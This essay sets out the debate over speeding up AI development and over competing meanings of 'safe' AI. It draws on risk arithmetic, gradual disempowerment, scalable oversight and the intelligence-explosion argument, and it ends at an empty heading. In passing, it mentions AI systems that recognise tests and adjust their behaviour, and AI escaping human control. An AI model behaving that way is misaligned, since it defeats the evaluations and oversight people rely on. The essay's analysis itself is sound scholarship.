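# Does the value of intelligence justify speeding up AI, and what should "safe" development mean?

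## The question and the words it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do mental work, such as writing, planning, programming and proving theorems. The leading companies aim to build systems that match and then surpass people at nearly all such work. Supporters expect these systems to cure diseases, speed up science and make people richer. Critics, and many supporters, fear that the same systems could kill people on a large scale, escape human control, or leave people less able to think and work for themselves. The dispute over the pace of AI development is about whether the likely benefits, weighed against these risks, are a reason to build more capable AI sooner, and what a developer has to prevent before anyone can fairly call its work safe.

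By December 2026 AI was advancing very fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent results a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI wrote in a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

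### The argument for acceleration

Acceleration means deliberately bringing more capable AI sooner than it would otherwise arrive. The bluntest case for speed comes from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto, as Fortune (2023) quoted it, holds that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and likens the resulting deaths to murder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the case with more care. Disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people every day, writes Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, so a world that does without advanced AI is on a dangerous path too. Step by step, the reasoning runs as follows:

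1. Intelligence is very valuable.
2. More capable AI supplies more of it.
3. It is better to have that intelligence sooner than later.
4. The gain from having it sooner exceeds the risk that the extra speed adds.

Therefore, people should speed up the development of AI.

Premise 1 sounds too obvious to need testing, and Klotz (2026) remarks in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that people rarely examine it. Conceptual argument and the history of species and societies can both help test it, as long as we distinguish the kinds of value that Klotz does. Intelligence might help a species survive, be useful as a means to other ends, or be worth having for its own sake. The finding that people with higher cognitive ability tend to earn more is evidence that intelligence is useful, but not that it helps a species survive.

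Of the premises, premise 2 is the one experiments can test best. An AI can be highly intelligent without making its users more able, so researchers give AI help to some people and not others, then take it away and compare what each group can do. Hospitals, schools and companies also have records of what happened after they began using AI. Both kinds of evidence concern existing systems, so they are an uncertain guide to much more capable ones.

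Premise 3 mixes fact with ethics. Mortality statistics show how many people die during a year of delay. A cure that arrives after that year is too late for them, though humanity as a whole still gets it. Whether their loss or humanity's delay should guide the decision is a moral question that more mortality data can't settle.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, and no single kind of evidence can establish it. A formal model can show what follows from given assumptions about danger and benefit, but someone has to supply those assumptions. Incidents with current systems show that particular failures occur. Surveys and public statements record what people believe about the chance of disaster, but nobody has measured that chance directly.

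Premise 4 is about *added* risk, so it matters whether waiting would lower the chance of disaster. Someone who puts that chance at 20 percent but thinks waiting wouldn't change it has no safety reason to wait, while someone who puts it at 2 percent but thinks a year of safety research would halve it does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so *how* to build AI is as much a question as *whether* to. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. In 2023 he saw little use for it, because the models of that period were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly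 reduce the risk.

### Intelligence, AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and reach goals across many kinds of problem, in people or in machines. This is close to the definition that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, reached after comparing many earlier ones: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They left out learning and understanding because an agent would need both to succeed so widely. The definition doesn't specify the agent's goals, so a system could meet it in full while pursuing something that harms everyone else. Premise 1 is therefore safest when it includes a condition about whose goals the intelligence serves. Klotz objects more fundamentally that "intelligent" is a judgement on how well a system copes with particular situations, so nobody can assess the value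 of intelligence in the abstract.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, but definitions differ in how much ability they require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, applies the term to AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and warns that other definitions are not equivalent. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, prefers a scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can handle the mental tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI can also achieve exceptional feats such as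 new scientific theories. Legg expects three to six years between the two, so the choice of definition alone can shift a forecast of AGI by that much.

Superintelligence usually means an AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the AI to be more capable than large organisations of people. A machine that outdid every individual chemist but not a pharmaceutical company would meet only the first definition.

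AI capability here means what an AI system can do, while human capability means what people can do and judge for themselves, including without AI help. One can rise while the other falls, and much of the case against premise 2 depends on that possibility.

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds values to this definition, and notes that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. Behaviour is a weaker target than goals or values, because some AI systems now recognise when they are being tested and adjust what they do. Alignment also does not guarantee safety. An AI that carries out its user's wishes will help a user attack a hospital's computers, unless its developer has built in another safeguard.

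### The options between full speed and a ban

People often argue about AI as though the only choices were to build it or to stop. The actual range is wider.

| Option | What happens to AI capability |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | It grows faster than it would without a deliberate push |
| Default pace | It grows as fast as companies' ordinary plans and competition carry it |
| Pacing | It keeps growing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up |
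| Pause | It stops growing for a limited time |
| Conditional prohibition | It may not pass a given level until certain conditions hold |
| Permanent ban | It may never pass that level |

The default pace is already rapid. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together, these multiply to a roughly tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better methods. Someone who opposes slowing down may want only this default pace. Andreessen's sentence about lost lives is an objection to deceleration, and a person could accept it without wanting governments to speed AI up.

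Pacing can mean several different rules. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes four. A government could order a temporary pause, for instance by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. It could instead set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves little for making models stronger. It could let companies automate their research only with older models, perhaps nine months old. Or it could cap risk directly, with outside assessors judging whether a company stays below a limit such as a 1 percent existential risk per month. The group prefers the last rule in principle, but considers it hard to carry out well and easier for a government to abuse.

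In that scheme a pause is one way of pacing. But as Amodei uses the word, pacing does not halt training or technical progress, and he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Two people who say they favour pacing may therefore disagree about whether AI capability should stop growing.

The best-known proposals for a halt leave open the possibility of building superintelligence later. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for stopping early because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, but it too objects to *premature* creation. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,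 who want a global ban under a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

One person can also fit more than one row of the table. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a leading proponent of acceleration, but also quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". For many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom would have developers move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

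### Catastrophe, hazard and expected value

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, and gives several million deaths as an example of the broader category. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that public debate tends to group mass death, the collapse of states, extinction and loss of control together, although they are very different outcomes. Survivors might rebuild after a war that killed a billion people, but a population that had permanently lost control of its future might have no chance to recover, even if nobody had died. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*,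 observes that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so extinction is a catastrophe because it comes early.

Because the dispute is about timing, we need to express danger per unit of time. Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. (Risk managers also use the word for any potential source of harm.) *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the arithmetic. A hazard of 0.01 a month over twelve months gives a cumulative hazard *H* of 0.12, and the probability that the harm occurs within the year is 1 − e^(−*H*), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a harm that first happens in March cannot first happen in June.

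Gan divides the hazard from AI into two parts. State hazard comes from having a model of a given strength in the world, and it accumulates with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far AI capability advances, regardless of how long the advance takes. Spreading the same advance over more months therefore adds state hazard without changing step hazard. A pause suspends step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. On this account, slowing down does not by itself make anyone safer, but it can be justified by safety research done in the meantime, which lowers the hazard of every later model. No one knows how much protection a month of that research provides.

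To compare such dangers with benefits, both sides of the dispute usually use expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, acceleration would bring cures forward and save 10 million people, about a sixth of those who die in a year at Bostrom's daily rate. It would also add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 8 billion × 0.001, or 8 million lives, which leaves a net gain of 2 million. If the added chance is two in a thousand, the expected loss rises to 16 million and acceleration has a net loss of 6 million. Gains and losses are equal at 1.25 in a thousand. Present estimates of AI risk are far too imprecise to distinguish between these cases.

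Nobody can call a course of action "too risky" without first saying which losses count. The figures above fit a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts possible future people. If the catastrophe would also prevent 80 billion future lives, the one-in-a-thousand chance means an expected loss of 88 million lives against the same 10 million saved, so acceleration does far more expected harm than good, although no probability has changed. The sum also leaves out losses other than lives, such as a permanent loss of human control that killed no one, or a generation that never learned to reason without a machine. A developer who counts only deaths will therefore accept a looser standard of safety than one who also counts lost control and lost skill, even if they agree about every probability.

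## What people mean when they call AI development safe

A developer who calls its work safe may mean that few people will get hurt, that humanity will survive, or something else. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes AI safety as a "boundary object", a term that different communities can share because each interprets it differently. This looseness helps governments draft joint declarations, but it is a problem for anyone who has to decide whether a particular AI system may go ahead.

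Most of what people mean by "safe" AI development falls under five conceptions. We can work out what each would require of a developer by asking who might be harmed, what we are comparing the outcome with, how much harm is too much, and who decides. Few writers answer all four questions, so some entries in this table are our interpretation.

| Conception | Harm to whom? | Compared with what? | Above what threshold? | Judged by whom? |
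|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk of harm | People exposed to the system, property, the environment | The other options in that setting | The most risk that those affected would accept | Regulators and the people affected |
| Avoiding catastrophe | Humanity | A future in which people survive and keep control | Mass death or permanent loss of control | Mostly specialists |
| Reducing every harm | Anyone whom AI harms | Other uses of the same effort | None | Experts on each kind of harm |
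| Keeping humans in control | People collectively | The influence people have now | A loss they cannot reverse | Unsettled |
| Preserving human capability | Users, and those who rely on their skill | What users could do, or would have learned to do, without AI | Unsettled | Unsettled: the user, a profession or the public |

### Acceptable risk of harm

Engineers who build railways and nuclear plants call a system safe when the remaining risk is acceptable, without promising that nothing will ever go wrong. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) applies this idea to AI and defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

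Risk here is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, but two risks of the same size may not be equally acceptable. A one-in-ten chance of killing one person and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing a thousand people both come to 0.1 expected deaths, yet a town might reasonably accept one and refuse the other. Habli regards acceptability as a social matter that depends on who bears the risk and what the alternatives are. The people affected, or representatives they trust, should therefore take part in the decision.

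Safety here mainly concerns physical and psychological harm. Habli regards bias, loss of privacy and threats to democracy as serious whether or not they count as safety problems, and wants developers to consider them where they affect safety. For example, a measure that protected patients by unjustly restricting their freedom would need to be reconsidered.

This approach works best when an AI has a definite job. Engineers testing an AI that reads road signs can list its hazards, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and estimate how often each would cause a crash. A general-purpose model has no single job to test, and a company that adapts someone else's model often cannot inspect it or its training data well enough to make the estimate. Superintelligence also has no record of past failures. We can still use the engineers' definition to see what kind of judgement to make about such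 a system, but we lack an estimate of how likely it is to cause harm.

### Catastrophe alone, or every harm

Many people who work on AI safety use "safety" to mean something larger than preventing accidents. The European Network for AI Safety, a consortium of researchers and policymakers, describes the field as safeguarding humanity from uncontrollable AI. This definition excludes problems such as an AI unfairly refusing loans.

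In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this view the Catastrophic Conception and argue against it. Under their own "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. That covers bias, misinformation and lost privacy as well as terrorism and rogue AI. Research on who may legitimately hold power, or on how AI could help people flourish, still falls outside the definition unless it also aims to reduce harm.

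They argue against narrowing the field of AI safety partly on the basis of what its researchers already do. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods do not depend on the size of the harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. A definition of safety that includes only catastrophic harm would divide research that uses the same methods.

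Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a field limited to catastrophic risks would prevent less harm. Funders who supported only work on catastrophe would reject other projects without judging their merits. A researcher with a useful result about today's models would have to add a claim about future ones for it to count as safety research, and mostly those who already believed in the danger would bother. Companies could profess concern about distant disasters while resisting rules on present harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object on similar grounds to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because engineering methods are poorly suited to questions such as whether an intelligent agent would have reason to seek power.

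One worry about the broad definition is that it would leave too little funding for work on preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't. Their reply assumes that funders can compare very different projects. A group that reduces discrimination in lending can count the applicants who now get fair decisions, but a group that lowers the chance of extinction has nothing similar to count. If funders favour what they can measure, work on preventing catastrophe could lose funding even when it would prevent more harm.

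Yudkowsky, who wants a global ban on superintelligence, says in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that stopping AIs from killing everyone and getting banks' AIs to make fair loans should have different names because the risks are different. People could still fund both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, however, want more contact between researchers working on the two problems, and think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

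The Safety Conception defines a field of research, so it can help to rank projects. But it gives developers no threshold at which an AI becomes safe enough to build or release, and neither side of this dispute supplies one.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the word "safe" came to cover so much. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of words about harm. A word creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. The term has since spread horizontally to offices and the internet, and vertically to single or unintended acts.

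Fearnley and Habli take their baseline from safety science, where harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. They find that in AI the word "safety" has spread horizontally to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and to existential risk. It has also spread vertically, from severe psychological injury down to everyday mental wellbeing, including distress and overdependence among chatbot users.

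On that baseline, human extinction is a recent addition to the idea of safety. But *Alignment and safety part one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that "AI safety" was until recently the most common name for technical work on existential risk from AI. From that starting point, bias is the later addition. The history of the term therefore doesn't settle which harms developers ought to prevent, and Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether its widening is good or bad.

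Now that "safety" covers more kinds of harm, developers have more reason to specify which harms they have considered, and assessors have more reason to examine how different risks combine. But the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Such a broad meaning also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in AI capability as an improvement in safety.

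### Keeping humans in control

These conceptions can conflict in practice. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* argues that a measure can promote alignment in one sense and undermine it in another. For example, an AI that does exactly what its owner wants may still leave people as a whole with less control over their future.

Loss of control usually brings to mind an AI that seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any AI seizing anything. Their argument runs as follows:

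1. People depend on large social systems, chiefly the economy, culture and the state. These systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep the systems working in their favour partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
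4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI can pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Each system affects the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

A cup of coffee illustrates the second step. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it because someone pays them, and the customer can pay because they do useful work too. About 60 percent of US national output goes to labour, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. If AI did the work, people would lose the influence that wages give them over what the economy produces. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

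This result can come about without anyone intending it, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Merely expecting automation can be enough to start the process, since few people will train for years to do a job they think AI is about to take. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it connects the loss of control to the loss of skill.

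Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have a shrinking share of economic power. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. People who define safety differently would disagree most about the relative case. Nobody has died or fallen ill, so a safety engineer might have no injury to record, while someone who defines safety as human control would see a catastrophe.

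Some versions of the argument include a disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes it to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' version doesn't require such an event, so there may never be a day when people can see that they have lost control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that society would decline so quietly. He objects that these accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and that they leave out organised resistance and conflict. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take over could provoke an upheaval long before AI could do so.

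Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that people who noticed the danger might still fail to stop it because the companies that benefit would be gaining influence over the laws and attitudes that resistance depends on. Neither side has measurements that would settle the matter. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance can fail, and a violent struggle over AI would itself be harmful. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore shows how it could happen, but not how likely it is.

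It also explains why the table lists no settled judge for this conception. Governments would normally decide whether citizens still had enough influence, but they are among the institutions that may no longer be accountable to citizens.

### Whether a skill given up by choice is a harm

People more often treat the loss of human capability as one harm among several than as the definition of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a list of AI harms that includes users' over-reliance on AI under the heading of autonomy. Safety engineers have long studied why pilots perform worse with cluttered cockpit displays, but their concern is that the pilots could crash.

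Pope Leo XIV chose something broader to protect. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal letter setting out Catholic teaching, concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The pope signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of workers. The date links AI to the Church's teaching about work. Safeguarding a person is a larger task than preventing injury, and the phrase could cover both human control and human capability, but developers could not derive a safety threshold from it.

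Losing a skill is not obviously harmful. Someone who uses a calculator may forget how to do long division, and a driver who follows satellite navigation may stop learning routes, but both have gained time. If they understood what they were giving up and would make the same choice again, it is hard to say that the tool has harmed them.

Often, however, nobody made that choice. The driver chose to follow directions on many separate evenings but never decided to become unable to manage without them. A child who has had the tool from the start could never compare life with and without the skill, so never-skilling is harder to excuse by consent than deskilling.

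Relying on a tool may also harm other people. A tourist who can't navigate when their phone battery dies will mostly waste their own afternoon, but if an ambulance driver has the same problem, a patient may die. And even when it is harmless for one person to rely on the tool, it can be harmful if everyone does, because eventually nobody can teach the skill or notice when the tool is wrong.

The calculator is a weak precedent for AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a calculator does the arithmetic but its user still has to understand how to apply it, whereas AI increasingly does both. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a basket of groceries should not cost £4,000, but they may miss the error if they have handed over the reasoning as well.

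Even people who don't value skill for its own sake have a reason to preserve it, because people need skill to supervise AI. A supervisor who can't tell a good answer from a bad one can't correct the system that gave it. Losing skill plausibly weakens supervision, but the link is weaker than it first appears, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that developers already rely on this difference when they train models on people's ratings of their output.

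Researchers working on "scalable oversight" are looking for ways to supervise models that know more or can do more than their supervisors. In one method, called debate, an AI defends its answer against challenges from another AI, and a person decides which of them won. The person may be able to do this without being able to assess the original answer. If such methods work, a person can supervise an AI that is much more skilled than they are.

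Methods for supervising AI models still have to be tested. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a test called "sandwiching", which uses tasks that a model does better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert checks the result. Researchers hope that a method that passes this test will also work on tasks that no human expert can do. If experts lost their skill, researchers could run the test on fewer tasks.

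The need for people to supervise AI is a strong reason to keep some of them highly skilled in fields where errors are serious, but a weak reason for everyone to learn to navigate without a phone. That need would shrink if AI systems became demonstrably better than people at checking one another, although people who stopped checking for that reason would also give up some control.

### Why preventing failures might make things worse

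All five conceptions seem to imply that preventing failures makes AI safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that it could make AI more dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and help her climb higher before she falls. Anyone who cares about her should refuse, since a fall from four feet may break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her.

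The corresponding argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will occur at some point. (The authors suggest counting events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

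Therefore, we should not adopt the safety measures.

The argument applies only to precautions that allow something to grow more dangerous before it fails. It does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because that does not lead surgeons to build ever more dangerous instruments.

Whether a safety measure reduces expected deaths depends largely on how likely AI is to fail even with it. Suppose that without the measure, AI will fail early and kill 10,000 people. With the measure, there is a probability *p* that it never fails, and otherwise it fails later and kills a million. The expected number of deaths with the measure is (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000, which is below 10,000 only if *p* is above 99 percent. If the later failure would kill just 20,000, any *p* above 50 percent is enough. These figures are invented, but in general, the faster the possible damage grows, the higher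 *p* must be for the measure to reduce expected deaths.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimist's reply that safety measures will improve fast enough to prevent the failure, because safety depends on fallible people and devices. It also requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Using AI for protection might keep safety and danger in balance on average, but danger would sometimes exceed safety, and the later that happened, the worse it would be.

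Another reply is that the argument looks only at the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when we can save only the village. Saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000, so we should save it. They accept this reasoning when the later disasters are certain and nothing we do affects them, but they think neither condition clearly holds for AI. An early disaster might lead people to prevent the next, while an AI that seemed safe might attract investment and bring the final disaster closer.

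People could also try to limit the damage from a failure, as a net would for the climber. The authors answer that some damage, such as death, is irreversible, and that a measure that also delays the failure will make the damage greater. They allow that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because she could grab one as she fell. They consider the idea that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final disaster too speculative to rely on.

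The comparison with climbing has a weakness that matters for policy, because a climber with a broken ankle stops climbing, but AI developers may repair the fault and carry on. Unless the early failure stops them, slows them down or teaches them something, it only adds to the total number of victims. Cappelen and colleagues say that their reasoning applies again to each new climb, but repeating it does not make the early fall any more useful. Their argument is more convincing as a warning about safety work that lets companies release stronger systems they would otherwise have held back. Pacing and pauses limit the height of the climb, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that their argument might support.

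### A diagnostic AI that saves lives and erodes skill

A hypothetical hospital brings in an AI to diagnose disease. At first its doctors check the AI's work and catch some of its mistakes. After ten years of relying on the AI, they can no longer diagnose patients themselves. The figures below are invented.

| Who makes the diagnosis | Deaths a year from missed disease |
|---|---|
| Skilled doctors alone | 500 |
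| AI, checked by skilled doctors | 300 |
| AI, with doctors who have lost the skill | 400 |
| Doctors who have lost the skill, alone | 900 |

On the acceptable-risk conception, the hospital has a good case. Even after the doctors have lost their skill, the AI saves 100 lives a year compared with the old arrangement. It would have to be unavailable for a fifth of the year before deaths returned to 500. But patients could reasonably point out that an AI with skilled doctors would save another 100 a year. Habli also warns against judging a clinical AI mainly by doctors' past performance, which may be a poor guide to new situations. He notes that AI can do badly on rare diseases. Patients with those diseases might be worse off even though patients overall were better off.

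Someone concerned only with catastrophe would have little to say about a model failing at one hospital, but would take an interest if hospitals across the world depended on that model and it failed everywhere during a pandemic.

Under the Safety Conception, safety research would properly include the doctors' lost skill, the resulting extra deaths and any bias in the AI's diagnoses. The gap between 400 deaths and 300 would be an obvious place to start. Whether the hospital should use the AI in the meantime is a separate decision.

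As for control, the hospital can still switch the AI off, but doing so would now lead to 500 more deaths a year, compared with 200 when the doctors were skilled. If the supplier doubled its fee or changed how the AI chose between treatments, the hospital would find it hard to refuse, even though it had kept every legal right to do so.

Someone who wants to preserve human capability would count the doctors' loss of skill as a harm even if no patient suffered from it. The hospital could respond by having doctors work without the AI one day in ten. If that were enough to keep them skilled, deaths would be 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 500, or 320 a year. This is 80 fewer than with doctors who had lost the skill, so in this case the same policy would preserve skill and save lives.

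The two aims conflict if skilled doctors catch none of the AI's mistakes. Deaths with the AI are then 400 a year whether or not the doctors are skilled, and the practice days raise the total to 410. Judged by deaths alone, keeping the doctors able to diagnose would be worth those ten extra deaths a year only if the AI were unavailable for more than about nine days a year.

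## Why intelligence is valued, and how far more of it helps

Whether doctors should keep a skill that saves no extra lives depends on why people value intelligence. Intelligence can have survival value, instrumental value (as a means to other ends) or intrinsic value (for its own sake), and it can have one without the others. Weapons scientists may be very useful to their government while making the species less likely to survive, and a retired astronomer may understand the stars even though that knowledge is of no use to anyone.

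### Survival value and the horseshoe crab

The case that intelligence helps survival starts with the success of our species. Seventy thousand years ago there were perhaps a few hundred thousand people, and now there are more than eight billion, on every continent. Humans have eradicated smallpox, and their average lifespan has risen from about 30 years before farming to over 70. Other animals seem to benefit from large brains too. Klotz cites 2007 research by Sol and colleagues that found that bird species with relatively larger brains have lower death rates in the wild.

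Klotz replies that the human record is far too short to prove much. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, without anything like general intelligence. Large brains may even be a handicap for a species. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found in 2016 that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

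Klotz finds no sign that more intelligent animals did better in any mass extinction. An asteroid impact 66 million years ago, and the environmental collapse that followed, wiped out about 76 percent of species. The survivors tended to have small bodies and varied diets, and many lived in burrows or water. Mammals were among them, but their brains grew larger only afterwards, as they moved into habitats that the dinosaurs had left empty.

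Klotz's most serious charge is that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it. People took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. He thinks even a well-aligned AGI would bring the same danger, since people can turn any powerful problem-solving ability to destructive ends. He does not call for a ban, but he wants those who build AGI to bear the burden of showing that the risks are manageable.

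The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair to humans, though. *Homo sapiens* is one species, while the 450 million years belong to a group of related genera in which individual species have appeared and died out. If we likewise include our ancestors back to the mammals that survived the asteroid, our lineage is at least 66 million years old. Klotz also concedes that we are comparing ourselves with the unintelligent lineages that lasted, and not with the many that vanished. He is right that nobody has shown general intelligence to be good for long-term survival. But his stronger suggestion that it may be bad for survival also has little support, because we have only one such species to observe and it is still alive.

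The mass extinctions are even weaker evidence about a species that can build rockets. A clever dinosaur was no better off than a stupid one, because neither could foresee the asteroid or stop it. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his argument but considers it speculative, since no intelligent species has yet prevented its own extinction. It is less speculative than he suggests, because in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one.

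Klotz's better reply is that intelligence may create dangers faster than it removes them. The last asteroid impact on that scale was 66 million years ago, but people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years and already fear using them. Whether intelligence helps us survive probably depends more on how we handle the dangers we create than on asteroids. But his evidence is about the effects of having intelligence, while the dispute over AI is about adding more. If AI development stopped tomorrow, nuclear weapons would still exist, and more intelligence might help people control them or build something worse.

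People also value things other than survival. Few would trade a human life for a horseshoe crab's, however long the species lasts. Klotz partly accepts this, but argues that the practical case for AGI is also a claim about survival. That case is that AGI will solve urgent problems and improve human welfare, and much of it doesn't depend on survival. A drug that relieves arthritis makes people's lives better whether or not humanity lasts another million years.

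### Good's last invention

The case for instrumental value is much stronger, because intelligence will probably help people get whatever they want. Klotz himself describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire other abilities. Echolocation helps a bat find its way and catch insects, but general intelligence allowed humans, a species from the African savannah, to make clothing for the tundra and boats for the ocean.

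In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good extended this idea to machines that design other machines. Vernor Vinge's essay *The coming technological singularity* quotes the passage, which runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
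4. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to explain how we could control it. Without that condition, it could be our last invention because it destroys us.

Step 4 also needs an assumption about how quickly the improvements shrink, if they shrink at all. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale of ability. If each later gain is half the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never reaches 20. If every gain is at least 10 points, the total grows without limit. Neither pattern follows from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

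Good (1965) had a further reason for wanting the machine soon. He wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The four steps give a reason to think that such a machine would be powerful, but not that humanity would die out without it. Good also thought that one would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did, and humanity has survived.

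### Marginal returns to intelligence

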